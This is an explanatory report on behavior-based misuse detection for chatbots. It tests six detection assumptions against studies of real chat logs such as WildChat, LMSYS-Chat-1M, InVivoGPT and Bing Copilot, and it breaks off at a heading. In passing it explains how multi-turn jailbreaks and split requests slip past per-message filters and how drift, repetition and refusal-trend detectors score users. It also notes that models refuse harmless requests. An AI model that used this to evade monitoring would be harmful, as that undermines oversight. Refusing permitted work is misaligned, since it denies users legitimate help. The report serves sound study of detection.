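# What large studies of real chatbot logs show about normal user behavior

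## What is behavior-based misuse detection, and what does it assume about ordinary users?

Behavior-based misuse detection flags chatbot users by patterns in their activity as well as the content of individual messages. The patterns include how often people change the subject, reword a request, continue after the model declines, or send many similar prompts. Companies such as Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) look for such patterns in conversation logs, which contain the text of chats and usually the time, the model and some identifier of the user.

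The older tool is the content classifier, a program that scores a message or conversation for prohibited content. It works well enough when the wording itself is harmful, but much less well when every request looks innocent. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues at Anthropic, gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and only the series of requests shows which. The team therefore had a model summarize each interaction, then combine the summaries, usually hundreds from a single user, into a report on that user's overall activity. Human reviewers read the worrying reports and checked them against the original text.

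A user can also split one harmful aim across several requests, none of which a filter would flag. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines this problem as a conversation that breaks the rules as a whole, although each exchange, scored for risk on its own, stays below the filter's threshold. The definition also requires that a score computed from the history so far would have crossed a separate threshold. The rating scale in *TRACE* (2026), a method for judging adversarial conversations, has a grade for a similar case, in which the pattern of turns points toward harm but a helpful answer to the current message would contain nothing harmful.

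The pattern may span several conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes sophisticated misuse as many tasks spread over multiple sessions and accounts, and concludes that it is "not sufficient" to analyze each interaction separately and then discard the data. Anthropic therefore began keeping data for 30 days, starting with its Claude Fable 5 model.

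People who expect to be watched can change their behavior to evade any such detector. Ordinary users may also have habits that look like the patterns above, so a detector could flag them by mistake. Mistakes matter because of the scale of enforcement. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, for all reasons combined, between January and June 2026, and reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the same period.

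### Turns, conversations, sessions and accounts

A turn is one user message with the model's reply. Some studies count the message and the reply separately, which roughly doubles the number. A conversation is all the turns in one chat thread, which the user may reopen days later. A session is one continuous period of use, and it may cover several conversations or part of one. An account is the registration under which a provider groups a customer's activity. Suppose someone asks for a recipe at lunch, opens a new thread about a tax form ten minutes later, and returns to the recipe thread on Sunday. That account now has two conversations and two sessions. The first session includes the tax conversation and the start of the recipe conversation, and the second includes the rest of the recipe conversation.

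Researchers use these words loosely. For example, Mishra and colleagues call any ordered sequence of turns a session, which is closer to a conversation in the sense above. Public datasets seldom include accounts, so researchers usually use a hashed IP address (a scrambled network address) instead. This is imperfect because a whole household may share an address, and one person's address may change.

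The consequences of a flag for the user depend on whether the provider is judging a single exchange or a pattern of behavior. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), classifiers can steer or stop a reply during a conversation, while a pattern of violations can lead to a warning or, in severe cases, account termination. The company also looks for attack patterns across accounts. Microsoft gives business customers of its Azure OpenAI service, which sells access to OpenAI's models, a list of "potentially abusive users" among their own users. People are listed for a pattern of behavior, so there may be no single message that explains why someone is on the list.

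### How to count a detector's mistakes

Imagine a chatbot with 10,000 users, of whom 20 misuse it. A detector flags 118 people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusing the chatbot | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 100 | 9,880 | 9,980 |
| Total | 118 | 9,882 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 100 of 9,980, or about 1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 18 of 118, or 15%. Most of the users this detector flags have done nothing harmful, even though it flags only about one in a hundred harmless users.

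Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 users were misusing the chatbot and the detector worked as before. It would flag 450 of them along with 95 harmless users, and precision would rise to 83%. High precision on a test set can therefore mislead. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) reports 81.5% precision for a detector of multi-turn attacks, on a test set in which about 5.5% of the conversations were attacks. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports recall at a fixed false-positive rate because misuse is rare in real use but not in benchmarks. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) also reports recall this way, reaching 93.1% with the detector set to flag at most 5% of benign material.

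A detector's false-positive rate can be much higher per user than per conversation. If the rate is 1% per conversation and the errors are independent, a harmless person with 100 conversations has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. Activity level (how much someone uses the chatbot, usually measured in days active) therefore affects who gets flagged, even among people whose conversations are all harmless.

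A behavior helps detect misuse only if misusers show it clearly more often than other people do. Logs of ordinary use can undermine the assumption that a behavior signals misuse by showing that the behavior is common, but confirming the assumption also requires comparable records of misuse. If 30% of the harmless users in the invented population did something supposedly suspicious, flagging everyone who did it would catch at most 20 misusers along with 2,994 other people, a precision below 0.7%. The same requirement applies to each of the six assumptions below.

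### Assumption 1: abrupt topic changes hide intent

Someone with a prohibited aim has a reason to start with an innocent subject and move to the real one later. On this view, a change of subject is where the user either turns to that aim or tries to separate requests that belong together.

Mishra and colleagues' prototype measures this with a drift score. A program converts the user's opening request into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same with a summary of the conversation at each later turn. The score is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is 0 when they point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The researchers call drift a weak but general indicator and do not let it trigger an intervention alone. Because the score measures distance from the opening request and not from the previous message, a sudden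 shift and a gradual one that end in the same place get the same score.

People may use a single conversation for all their tasks. The assumption would be doubtful if harmless conversations often jumped between unrelated subjects, and even more doubtful if they did so about as often as conversations that contain prohibited requests. It would be more plausible if ordinary users mostly started a new conversation for each new subject.

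### Assumption 2: repeated rewording is probing

Rephrasing means asking for the same thing in different words. Retrying means repeating the same request, by resending the prompt or regenerating the answer. Both can help someone who is trying to jailbreak a model, which means getting it to do what its rules forbid. A model's answers vary with the wording and from one attempt to the next, so each new attempt is another chance to succeed. Corll cites earlier research which found that multi-turn jailbreaks are roughly equivalent to retrying the same attack.

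Corll's detector scores a conversation from 0 to 1 and blocks it at 0.7. It adds 0.7 when at least three consecutive pairs of user messages share many of the same three-word sequences, so repetition alone is enough to block a conversation, whatever the messages are about. Microsoft's more selective monitoring treats recurring jailbreak attempts as a sign of intent, which assumes that something in the content already looked like a jailbreak.

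The obvious innocent explanation for rewording a request is that the chatbot's previous reply was bad. Logs can help test this because they include the reply that came before each rewording. If people mostly rephrase after a reply that was wrong, vague or too long, and do so on subjects no provider restricts, then rewording is largely a sign of dissatisfaction. The number of attempts harmless users typically make also matters, since a detector could wait until the fourth or tenth attempt before flagging a user.

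### Assumption 3: persistence after a refusal, or hostile wording, shows bad intent

A user may not know that a request is off limits until the model refuses it, so a user who presses on after a refusal seems to do so knowingly. Mishra and colleagues describe users who reframe and escalate a restricted request until the model moves from refusing to helping. Their prototype marks each reply as a refusal or not, fits a straight line to these labels over the most recent turns, and raises the risk score when refusals are becoming less frequent. It therefore uses the model's behavior as evidence about the user's. But refusals also become less frequent when a person clears up a misunderstanding and then gets help.

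Treating persistence after a refusal as a sign of misuse assumes that the refusal was correct. If models often refuse permissible requests, users who persist may only be explaining what they meant. Evidence would count against the assumption if it showed that models refused many harmless requests and that users responded by adding context or restating an ordinary need. So would evidence that people with harmless requests persist as often as people with harmful ones.

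Hostile wording might signal misuse for a separate reason, which is that users with contempt for the model might also have contempt for its rules. This assumes that insults cluster around prohibited requests, and logs in which they mostly follow the model's own errors would be evidence against it. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), in effect from November 12, addresses abusive behavior toward its models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reports that the company limits the ban to "extreme cases" of repeated cruelty with no discernible purpose. Everyday frustration, criticism and testing fall outside it, and the main sanction is that Claude ends the chat, according to Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*. The rule prohibits cruelty to the model and does not treat insults as a clue to fraud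 or hacking.

### Assumption 4: departure from a user's own past is suspicious

Banks question card payments that don't fit a customer's usual spending, and the same reasoning applies to chatbots. A thief with a stolen password will probably use the account for different things than its owner does, at different hours and in different amounts. Anthropic tells its enterprise customers that stolen credentials are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behavior. The company also compares signs of abuse, such as unusual spikes in an account's activity, with "typical account usage patterns". That phrase could mean the account's own history or the habits of accounts in general, and the two comparisons would flag different people.

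Comparing users with their own past behavior assumes that this behavior is fairly regular. Logs would be evidence against that assumption if they showed that ordinary use comes in bursts with long gaps between them, or that people's topics and hours change considerably from month to month while the account stays with the same person. A student in exam week and an employee given a new project both depart from their usual behavior. Many users may also have too little history to establish a baseline.

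### Assumption 5: high volume or near-identical prompts mean abuse

Spam, fraud and propaganda are worthwhile only in bulk. Anthropic says it has seen state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Work of that kind plausibly produces templated traffic, meaning many prompts that repeat the same wording around changing content, typically sent by a program. No one types thousands of near-identical requests by hand in an afternoon, so such traffic at least shows that a machine is involved.

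It is unclear whether sending the same instruction thousands of times indicates misuse, since a shop translating its catalog or a researcher labeling survey answers would do the same. Providers tend to describe counting something narrower than total volume. Microsoft gives a higher abuse score when there is more content that its classifiers have judged harmful and severe, and OpenAI can add checks to every request from an account after its systems judge a high volume of requests risky. The simple assumption that heavy, repetitive use signals misuse would fail if most templated traffic in the logs were mundane and lawful, or if the heaviest users asked for much the same things as everyone else, only more often.

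### Assumption 6: many weak flags add up to strong evidence

Behavior-based detection combines weak signs of misuse, such as a change of subject, in the hope that several together will justify a ban when one alone would not. Under the right conditions, several signs can raise the probability of misuse much more than one does. The invented population has 20 misusers and 9,980 other users, so the odds that a given user is a misuser start at 1 to 499. If each flag is three times as common among misusers as among others, one flag raises the odds to 3 to 499, a probability of 0.6%. Six independent flags multiply the starting odds by 729, which raises the probability to 59%.

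Corll's formula starts with the score of the most suspicious turn, then adds 0.45 times the share of turns that contain suspicious phrases, 0.15 for each additional category of phrase, and bonuses for escalation and repetition. Four turns that each score 0.5 come to 0.95, well over the blocking threshold, whereas an average would stay at 0.5 however long the conversation ran. Mishra and colleagues first tried a weighted sum of topic drift, accumulated sensitive information and a decline in refusals. They keep it as a diagnostic aid but use a small trained network for detection.

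The weak point is the assumption that the flags are independent. Someone who talks to a chatbot all day will have more topic changes, rewordings, refusals and total messages than someone who uses it once a week. Because heavy use raises all four flags, together they may be little more informative than one. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) encountered a version of this problem in *PsychoPass*. They treated conversations as paths through a space of meanings and got near-perfect detection of attacks, then found that the number of turns explained most of that result. A smaller signal remained when they removed that feature. An analysis of ordinary logs should test whether the weak signs cluster in the same harmless users, and whether they still do after adjusting for activity level.

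## Where do the conversation records come from, and whom do they represent?

Testing the six assumptions requires records of normal chatbot use. Some researchers run a free chat website and publish what visitors type. Others gather chats that users have posted publicly, or pay people for their chat histories. Providers analyze their own logs and usually release only summary figures. The logs that anyone can download come mainly from visitors to free websites, who are not typical chatbot users.

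### Free chat websites

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains one million conversations that visitors held on the research team's website between April and August 2023. Visitors could chat with one model, compare two models of their choice side by side, or compare two anonymous models in the site's "Chatbot Arena". Nearly half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, an open model, and fewer than 1% were with GPT-4. Most of these users were therefore responding to models weaker than the best of 2023, and far weaker than today's.

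The site required no registration. The researchers counted 210,479 IP addresses, but each published record contains only a conversation ID, the model's name, the text, its language and a moderation label, so no one can link a person's conversations to each other. The researchers say most users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the chats as "evaluation sessions" in which people probe and compare models, often with adversarial or explicit prompts early on. A misuse detector would probably flag more people here than on an ordinary chatbot. Some prompts probably came from scripts. When Zheng and colleagues sorted a sample of prompts into 20 groups by topic, two groups contained many near-copies of one template.

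For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered users free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for their chat logs. Between April 2023 and the end of April 2024, they collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. Users didn't need an account, but they had to agree twice to have their chats collected and published. The published records include the time, country and state, browser details and a hashed IP address, so researchers can guess which conversations belong to the same person.

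The researchers partly reconstructed the conversations in WildChat, because the service recorded each turn separately. They joined turns by matching the earlier text, the IP address and the browser details. They had to relax the requirement that IP addresses match because some people's addresses changed mid-conversation.

WildChat's users were unusual in several ways. The chatbot was on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and it mainly attracted developers and others connected to the IT sector, according to Ai2, the research institute that distributes the dataset. Links to it also circulated on Reddit, which probably brought in members of particular forums. Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity attracted people who wanted conversations they would avoid on a service that knew who they were. Consistent with this, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages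 in WildChat, compared with about 3% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. The apparent rate of prohibited content can therefore differ almost fortyfold depending on how researchers obtained the chats.

A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, includes conversations up to July 2025. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, counted 4,743,336 conversations in it, but the public copy that Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) used held about 3.2 million. A percentage calculated on one copy may therefore not hold for the other.

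Much of the newer material did not come from people chatting. Hicke and Tomlinson classed a conversation as templated if at least 99 others began with the same 500 characters. By that rule, 39% of conversations in the public WildChat-4.8M dataset are templated. The most common template appears about 200,000 times and sets up a chatbot called Zexy for a group chat in a game. Most of the ten most common templates arrived in bursts after September 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson used only earlier conversations in their main analysis.

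### Chats that users made public

ShareChat collects conversations that people shared publicly from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude between April 2023 and October 2025. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports that one release contains 129,584 conversations, 73% of them from ChatGPT and fewer than 1% from Claude. These users wrote on the services they normally used, which is an advantage over WildChat. But they also chose which chats to share, and had little reason to include failed attempts. Suh and Chang (2026) warn in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* that public sharing may favor particular users and particular conversations from each user.

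*@GrokSet* (2026) gathers 182,707 public threads from X in which people addressed Grok, the chatbot built into that network, between March and early October 2025. Several people can take part in one thread, and all of them know that others are reading. The dataset excludes threads with fewer than two turns. It is useful for studying public arguments with a chatbot but a poor guide to what one person does in private.

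### Donated histories and paid tasks

Full chat histories avoid some of these problems. Karnam and colleagues recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants requested their ChatGPT data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right of access to their data, and shared it with the researchers for $5. The dataset, InVivoGPT, contains 138,231 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. People had written most of these chats before they heard of the study, so it is less likely to have changed what they wrote.

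The donors were still a selected group. Each needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excludes anyone who tried ChatGPT a few times and stopped. About 63% were under 35, 61% were men, and 30% paid for ChatGPT Plus. Half lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, Spain and France. People with something to hide presumably donate less often. The researchers also promised not to share the histories and to delete them within three years of the project's end, so no one else can check how often the donors rephrased a request or argued with a refusal.

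Two other 2026 collections cover more people. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses 202,590 conversations from 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The researchers recruited them through the crowdsourcing site Clickworker, and 44.5% were from India. Conversation research rarely covers these countries, but people who do online piecework may use ChatGPT differently from other people there. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses ChatGPT and Gemini histories from 2,626 people in the United States, recruited through the company Measure Protocol. They sent more than 1.1 million prompts between July and October 2025, or about 420 each.

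For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) paid 1,058 Prolific users to complete two everyday tasks they chose themselves with a chatbot, in ten minutes each. Participants could attach private notes explaining why they sent a message or how they reacted to a reply. The 10,174 notes are valuable because a log alone rarely explains why someone reworded a request. However, Jin and colleagues acknowledge that people who know they must explain themselves may behave more tidily than usual. The study's setting also excludes much of what behavior-based detection looks at, such as returning a week later or spending an evening on the same problem.

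### Providers' own logs

Providers can see how all their users behave. Hicke and Tomlinson, working at Microsoft, studied the English-language interface of Bing Copilot, the chatbot attached to Microsoft's search engine. Microsoft links a user's conversations through account logins and cookies, which are much more reliable than a hashed IP address. To study new users, the researchers excluded everyone who had appeared in the logs between January and March 2024, then followed the rest from April to September.

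Most people used Copilot on only a few days, so a simple random sample would have contained few heavy users. Hicke and Tomlinson instead drew about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, plus another 250 with 50 or more. This gave them 11,905 users and 812,650 conversations. Roughly half of the sampled users were active on at least 26 days, a far larger share than among Copilot users in general. The sample is good for comparing light and heavy users, but its overall averages don't describe the average user. To do that, the researchers drew a second sample of 175,061 conversations, about 1,000 from each day.

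OpenAI has the broadest data. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers the consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. Programs sorted a representative sample of conversations by subject and purpose. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the study covered 1.5 million conversations and no researcher read users' messages. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* notes that the study left out business and education accounts, people under 18 and logged-out users.

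OpenAI now updates these figures on a website called Signals. *Signals individual data* (2026) extends to September 2026 and is the most recent large source. According to an earlier version of the release, OpenAI classifies 100,000 messages from adults each month and adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy. The files give the share of messages by topic, age group, plan and similar categories. They don't include the text, the order of messages or the number of attempts someone made, so they offer almost no evidence about the behaviors in the six assumptions.

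According to method notes for data up to December 2025, OpenAI also removed content from users whose accounts had been deactivated or banned. That is reasonable in a study of normal use, but it removes both the misusers OpenAI caught and any harmless people it banned by mistake, the group that a study of wrongful flags would need most.

The same notes describe a change in sampling. Chatterji and colleagues picked a conversation at random and then one message from it, whereas Signals picks messages directly. If nine people each send one message and a tenth sends 91 in a single conversation, the tenth person gets 10% of the weight under the first method and 91% under the second. The two sets of figures can therefore differ even if no one's behavior has changed.

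| Dataset and source | Chats from | Size | User identifier | Unit counted, and average per conversation | Over-represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues | Apr–Aug 2023 | 1,000,000 conversations, 210,479 IP addresses | None in the release | Prompt with reply: 2.0 | People testing models |
| WildChat, Zhao and colleagues | Apr 2023–Apr 2024 | 1,039,785 conversations, 204,736 IP addresses | Hashed IP address | Prompt with reply: 2.5 | Technical users, people seeking anonymity |
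| WildChat-4.8M, Karnam and colleagues | 2023–Jul 2025 | 4,743,336 conversations, 2,641,054 IP addresses | Hashed IP address | Prompt with reply: 1.7 | The same groups, and scripts |
| Bing Copilot user sample, Hicke and Tomlinson | Apr–Sep 2024 | 812,650 conversations, 11,905 users | Logins and cookies | Every message: 6.0 | Heavy users, by design |
| InVivoGPT, Karnam and colleagues | Dec 2022–Jan 2026 | 138,231 conversations, 300 users | Donated account | Prompt with reply: 6.0 | Long-term users, young adults |
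| Four-country histories, *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* | Dec 2022–Feb 2026 | 202,590 conversations, 1,252 users | Donated account | Every message, including those from tools | Online pieceworkers |
| US histories, *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* | Jul–Oct 2025 | Over 1.1 million prompts, 2,626 users | Donated history | Prompts, in threads split by topic | People willing to share histories |
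| ThoughtTrace, Jin and colleagues | 2026 | 2,155 conversations, 1,058 users | Study participant | Every message: 7.9 | Young, educated, frequent users |
| ChatGPT study, Chatterji and colleagues | To Jul 2025 | 1.5 million conversations | Account, not released | One message per sampled conversation | Logged-in adults on consumer plans |
| Signals, OpenAI | Jul 2024–Sep 2026 | 100,000 messages a month in the first version | Account, not released | Single messages | The same group, weighted toward people who write more |

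### Is WildChat typical?

Researchers often use WildChat because it is large, free and includes imperfect user identifiers. Hicke and Tomlinson tested how typical it is by comparing it with Copilot. They used GPT-4o-mini to label each conversation with one of nine purposes, such as looking up a fact or generating text, and one of thirty subject areas. They then grouped Copilot users by days active (1 to 10, 11 to 25, and 26 or more) and measured how much WildChat's mix of labels differed from each group's.

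Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of proportions. Call the two sets P and Q, and let M be the average of the two, category by category. The divergence is

½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m),

where p, q and m are the shares of one category in P, Q and M, and the sums run over all categories. It is 0 when the two mixes are identical. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when they have no category in common. For example, if one chatbot's conversations are 90% coding and 10% recipes and another's are half and half, the divergence is about 0.15.

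| Copilot group compared with WildChat | Divergence by purpose | Divergence by subject |
|---|---|---|
| Active 1–10 days | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Active 26 days or more | 0.26 | 0.19 |

WildChat is closer to Copilot's most active users on both measures, but it differs noticeably even from them. The order of the figures is more informative than their size, which depends on the base of the logarithm and on whether the software reports the divergence or its square root. The difference between WildChat and Copilot doesn't come only from regular users, since people who visited WildChat on just a few days also asked about programming nearly three times as often as light Copilot users did.

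Some of the gap between WildChat and Copilot must come from Copilot's own unusual features. It belongs to a search engine, and about 62% of its conversations in early April 2024 were simple factual lookups. The comparison is therefore good evidence that WildChat does not represent light users of a mainstream chatbot, but weaker evidence about how WildChat's users differ from ChatGPT users in general.

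Suh and Chang's results suggest that reweighting WildChat to match the topics of a more representative source would not be enough to make it representative. They took 50,000 English conversations from each of seven datasets, hid the chatbot's replies, deleted identifying markers such as privacy tags, and trained a classifier to predict which dataset each conversation came from. The classifier was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing.

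Suh and Chang then selected subsets with the same mix of topics, purposes, follow-up types, numbers of turns and message lengths. Accuracy in telling two datasets apart fell by only three to six percentage points, to between 75% and 83% (guessing would give 50%), so something about how people write still differed between the sources. They didn't test misuse detectors, but a detector that relies on wording could plausibly have different error rates on two groups of users who ask for the same things.

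### How long is a conversation?

Jin and colleagues report that ThoughtTrace conversations have a median of 8 turns, compared with 2 in both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They count every message as a turn, including the chatbot's, so 2 turns means one prompt and one reply. By their count, conversations of that length make up over 60% of WildChat and over 67% of LMSYS-Chat-1M. This roughly agrees with Zhao and colleagues, who count a prompt and its reply together as one turn and found that about 41% of WildChat conversations had more than one. ThoughtTrace's median of 8 turns is about four exchanges, which fits a task with a ten-minute limit.

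LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations have a mean of 2.0 turns and apparently a median of 2, but the mean refers to exchanges and the median to messages. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* counts 1,498,473 user messages and as many replies in the dataset's 777,453 English conversations, or 1.9 exchanges each, which shows that the mean is measured in exchanges. The typical conversation has a single exchange, and a minority of longer ones raises the mean. In WildChat, 3.7% of conversations go beyond ten turns.

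Three datasets have an average conversation length of 6.0, but each uses a different unit. The Copilot user sample averages 6.0 messages, counting both sides, or three exchanges. InVivoGPT averages 6.0 exchanges. Threads in @GrokSet average 6.0 posts, written by Grok and any number of people. Copilot's day-by-day sample, which better represents conversations overall, averages about 4.6 messages, or 2.3 exchanges.

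Conversation length directly affects flag rates. Corll's repetition rule, for instance, requires at least three consecutive pairs of similar user messages, so it cannot flag anyone who has written fewer than four messages. In a dataset where most people write one message, such a rule will flag a tiny share of conversations, however repetitive people are in longer ones. A false-positive rate measured on WildChat could therefore be much too low for users who hold long conversations.

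The best evidence that such users are common outside WildChat comes from Karnam and colleagues, who compared WildChat with InVivoGPT. InVivoGPT's donors averaged 6.0 turns per conversation, compared with 1.7 in WildChat-4.8M, counting a prompt and its reply as one turn. Nearly 95% of WildChat's "users" had only one conversation, but that comparison is lopsided because every InVivoGPT donor had to have at least 100. Only 837 of the more than 2.6 million hashed IP addresses in WildChat-4.8M met the same conditions of 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.

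Karnam and colleagues therefore took a random 300 of those 837 and repeated the comparison.

| | All of WildChat-4.8M | 300 WildChat "power users" | 300 InVivoGPT donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations per user | 1.8 | 418 | 461 |
| Turns per conversation | 1.7 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Average time from start to end of a conversation | 0.2 hours | 0.4 hours | 16.6 hours |
| Average period of activity | 2 days | 333 days | 714 days |

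The two groups of 300 had similar numbers of conversations, but the donors' conversations were more than twice as long. The entry conditions therefore explain only part of the original gap. A likely reason for the rest is that ChatGPT saves people's threads, so they return to them, whereas WildChat was a website without accounts. The average of 16.6 hours supports this explanation, since few people type that long without stopping. Some of WildChat's power users may also be programs or shared networks, which would make their conversations a poor match for those of individual donors.

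Scripts probably distort the overall figures too. Subtracting the first WildChat release from the larger one leaves about 3.7 million newer conversations, which average only 1.4 turns. Hicke and Tomlinson found that bursts of templated prompts coincided with sharp rises in distinct IP addresses. Many of the "users" with one conversation may therefore be single requests from a program, and others may be people whose address had changed since their last visit. The 95% figure is not a reliable measure of the share of people who try a chatbot once and never return.

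InVivoGPT has the opposite bias. Its average of 6.0 comes from established ChatGPT users and depends heavily on a few very long threads (the standard deviation is 17.8), so an ordinary ChatGPT user's average could well be lower.

Studies differ in what they count as a conversation. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* keeps threads of ten or fewer prompts whole but splits longer ones wherever a substantial prompt shares no uncommon words with the one before. Each of its conversations is therefore often one topic within a thread. That suits its purpose, but its data would make topic changes within a conversation look rarer than they are. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* treats a whole ChatGPT thread as one session, even if the user returned to it over several weeks.

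### What no public dataset can show

None of these datasets records what users intended. Moderation labels describe the text of a message, so researchers can judge only whether a user's text looks harmless. A novelist and a poisoner may ask the same question about arsenic. ThoughtTrace comes closest to recording intent because its participants gave their reasons, but someone planning a fraud is unlikely to say so in a paid study. A provider that investigates an account may learn more, but no provider has released such findings alongside the logs.

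Deleted chats are also missing. OpenAI removes them from its samples, and a donated history presumably lacks whatever its owner had already deleted. People might delete a chat because it was embarrassing, concerned their health or broke the rules. Each reason is relevant to false flags, but the surviving logs don't show how often each applies. WildChat may have kept more of this material because visitors agreed in advance to publication, though they also knew that strangers might read what they wrote.

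The records also leave out most use of AI agents. An agent carries out a task over many steps, often running programs or searching files, and can generate hundreds of requests from one instruction. Signals excludes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026 according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026). The big public logs contain typed chats and templated prompts sent by scripts. Agents make repeated attempts and send many requests, which assumptions 2 and 5 treat as suspicious, so the chat logs probably understate how often harmless customers now produce those patterns.

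The last gap in these records is reliable user identification. The public logs with the most users identify them by hashed IP address or not at all, and the donated histories that follow real accounts are either small or closed to other researchers. Accounts don't always correspond to individual people either, since a family may share one and an employee may keep separate accounts for home and work. Providers still hold the data most relevant to a detector that assesses people by their record over months.

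## How often do ordinary users change the subject?

Ordinary users often change the subject, but estimates range from about 17% to 55% of messages after the first, partly because researchers count different things. One user may ask for a soup recipe and then, in the same conversation, for help with a lease. Another may open a new conversation for the lease. A third may keep to the recipe, asking for enough to feed twelve and then for a version without dairy. Assumption 1 is mainly about abrupt changes within a conversation, but a user could also hide an aim by spreading it over several conversations or approaching it in small steps.

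### Changes within one conversation

Some people rarely start a new conversation. One author of the study by Chatterji and colleagues, which sorted ChatGPT messages by topic, has explained that many people keep one conversation that jumps back and forth between topics, so no single label fits it. The author did not say how many people do this. Whole conversations give the most context, and a single message often gives too little, so the team labeled one message at a time but let the labeling model read the ten messages before it.

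Few studies count subject changes directly. The largest count comes from *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which uses GPT-4o to label user messages in WildChat conversations with more than one exchange. Opening requests made up 27.1% of these messages, and new requests made up 40.4%. About 55% of the messages after the first were therefore new requests, or roughly 1.5 per conversation.

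The paper's definition of a new request was broad, covering a new topic, a substantially different version of the original request, and unrelated input. It included cases that few readers would call a change of subject. In one of the paper's examples, the user types "hi" and then asks for a poem. In another, the user asks for two different phrases in Viennese dialect.

The labeling prompt also compared each message with the opening request rather than the previous message. If someone asks for a birthday greeting and then sends nine messages about a Python problem, this method counts nine new requests, whereas comparing consecutive messages would count one. Mishra and colleagues' drift score has a similar weakness.

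ThoughtTrace, a study also led by Chuanyang Jin, used a narrower test. GPT-5.4 compared each message with the user's previous one and labeled it completely new only if it moved to an unrelated topic or context. 12.5% of user messages got that label, or about 17% of those after the first. But participants had a ten-minute limit and a button for starting a new chat, so they had less reason to change the subject than someone in an endless conversation.

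Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, studied 350 conversations of five to ten exchanges from WildChat and ShareLM, a similar collection. GPT-5 judged 36.4% of the later messages to be self-contained, meaning that a model could answer them without seeing the earlier conversation. A self-contained message may stay on the same subject, as when a person learning Python asks a series of complete questions. The team selected conversations by keyword and removed those that a classifier rated toxic, so the sample probably lacks some of the subject changes that matter most to a misuse detector.

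| Study | Conversations | Compared with | What counts | Share of messages after the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, WildChat | More than one exchange, 2023–2024 | Opening request | New topic, very different version, or unrelated input | About 55% |
| Huang and colleagues | 350 with 5–10 exchanges | Everything earlier | Request that needs no earlier context | 36.4% |
| Jin and colleagues, ThoughtTrace | Paid participants, 2026 | Previous user message | Unrelated topic or context | About 17% |

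The lowest figure best matches what people usually mean by changing the subject, but it comes from the most artificial setting. The rate in everyday use could well be higher, especially for people who keep one long thread.

Conversations also vary widely around the average. Huang and colleagues read 50 conversations and found three common patterns. Some users gave the model a long text and asked questions about it. Others worked on one thing throughout, such as a piece of faulty code. A third group sent a series of loosely related requests, each of which made sense alone. Subject changes are probably concentrated in this third kind of conversation.

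Users can also switch tasks within coding conversations. Zhong, Zou and Adams (2025), in *Developer-LLM Conversations*, extracted 587,568 coding conversations from a later WildChat release. In 383 conversations about AI tools for business, the topic with the longest conversations on average, they labeled by hand why users sent each follow-up. In the most common sequence of three follow-ups, the user moved to a different problem each time. This pattern made up 16.0% of all such sequences, and the next most common made up 2.3%. The result covers only one topic, and 81% of all the coding conversations had just one exchange, so the user had no chance to switch.

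Zheng and colleagues identified 20 topic groups in prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which show what people asked about but not how often they changed the subject.

### How reliable are the labels?

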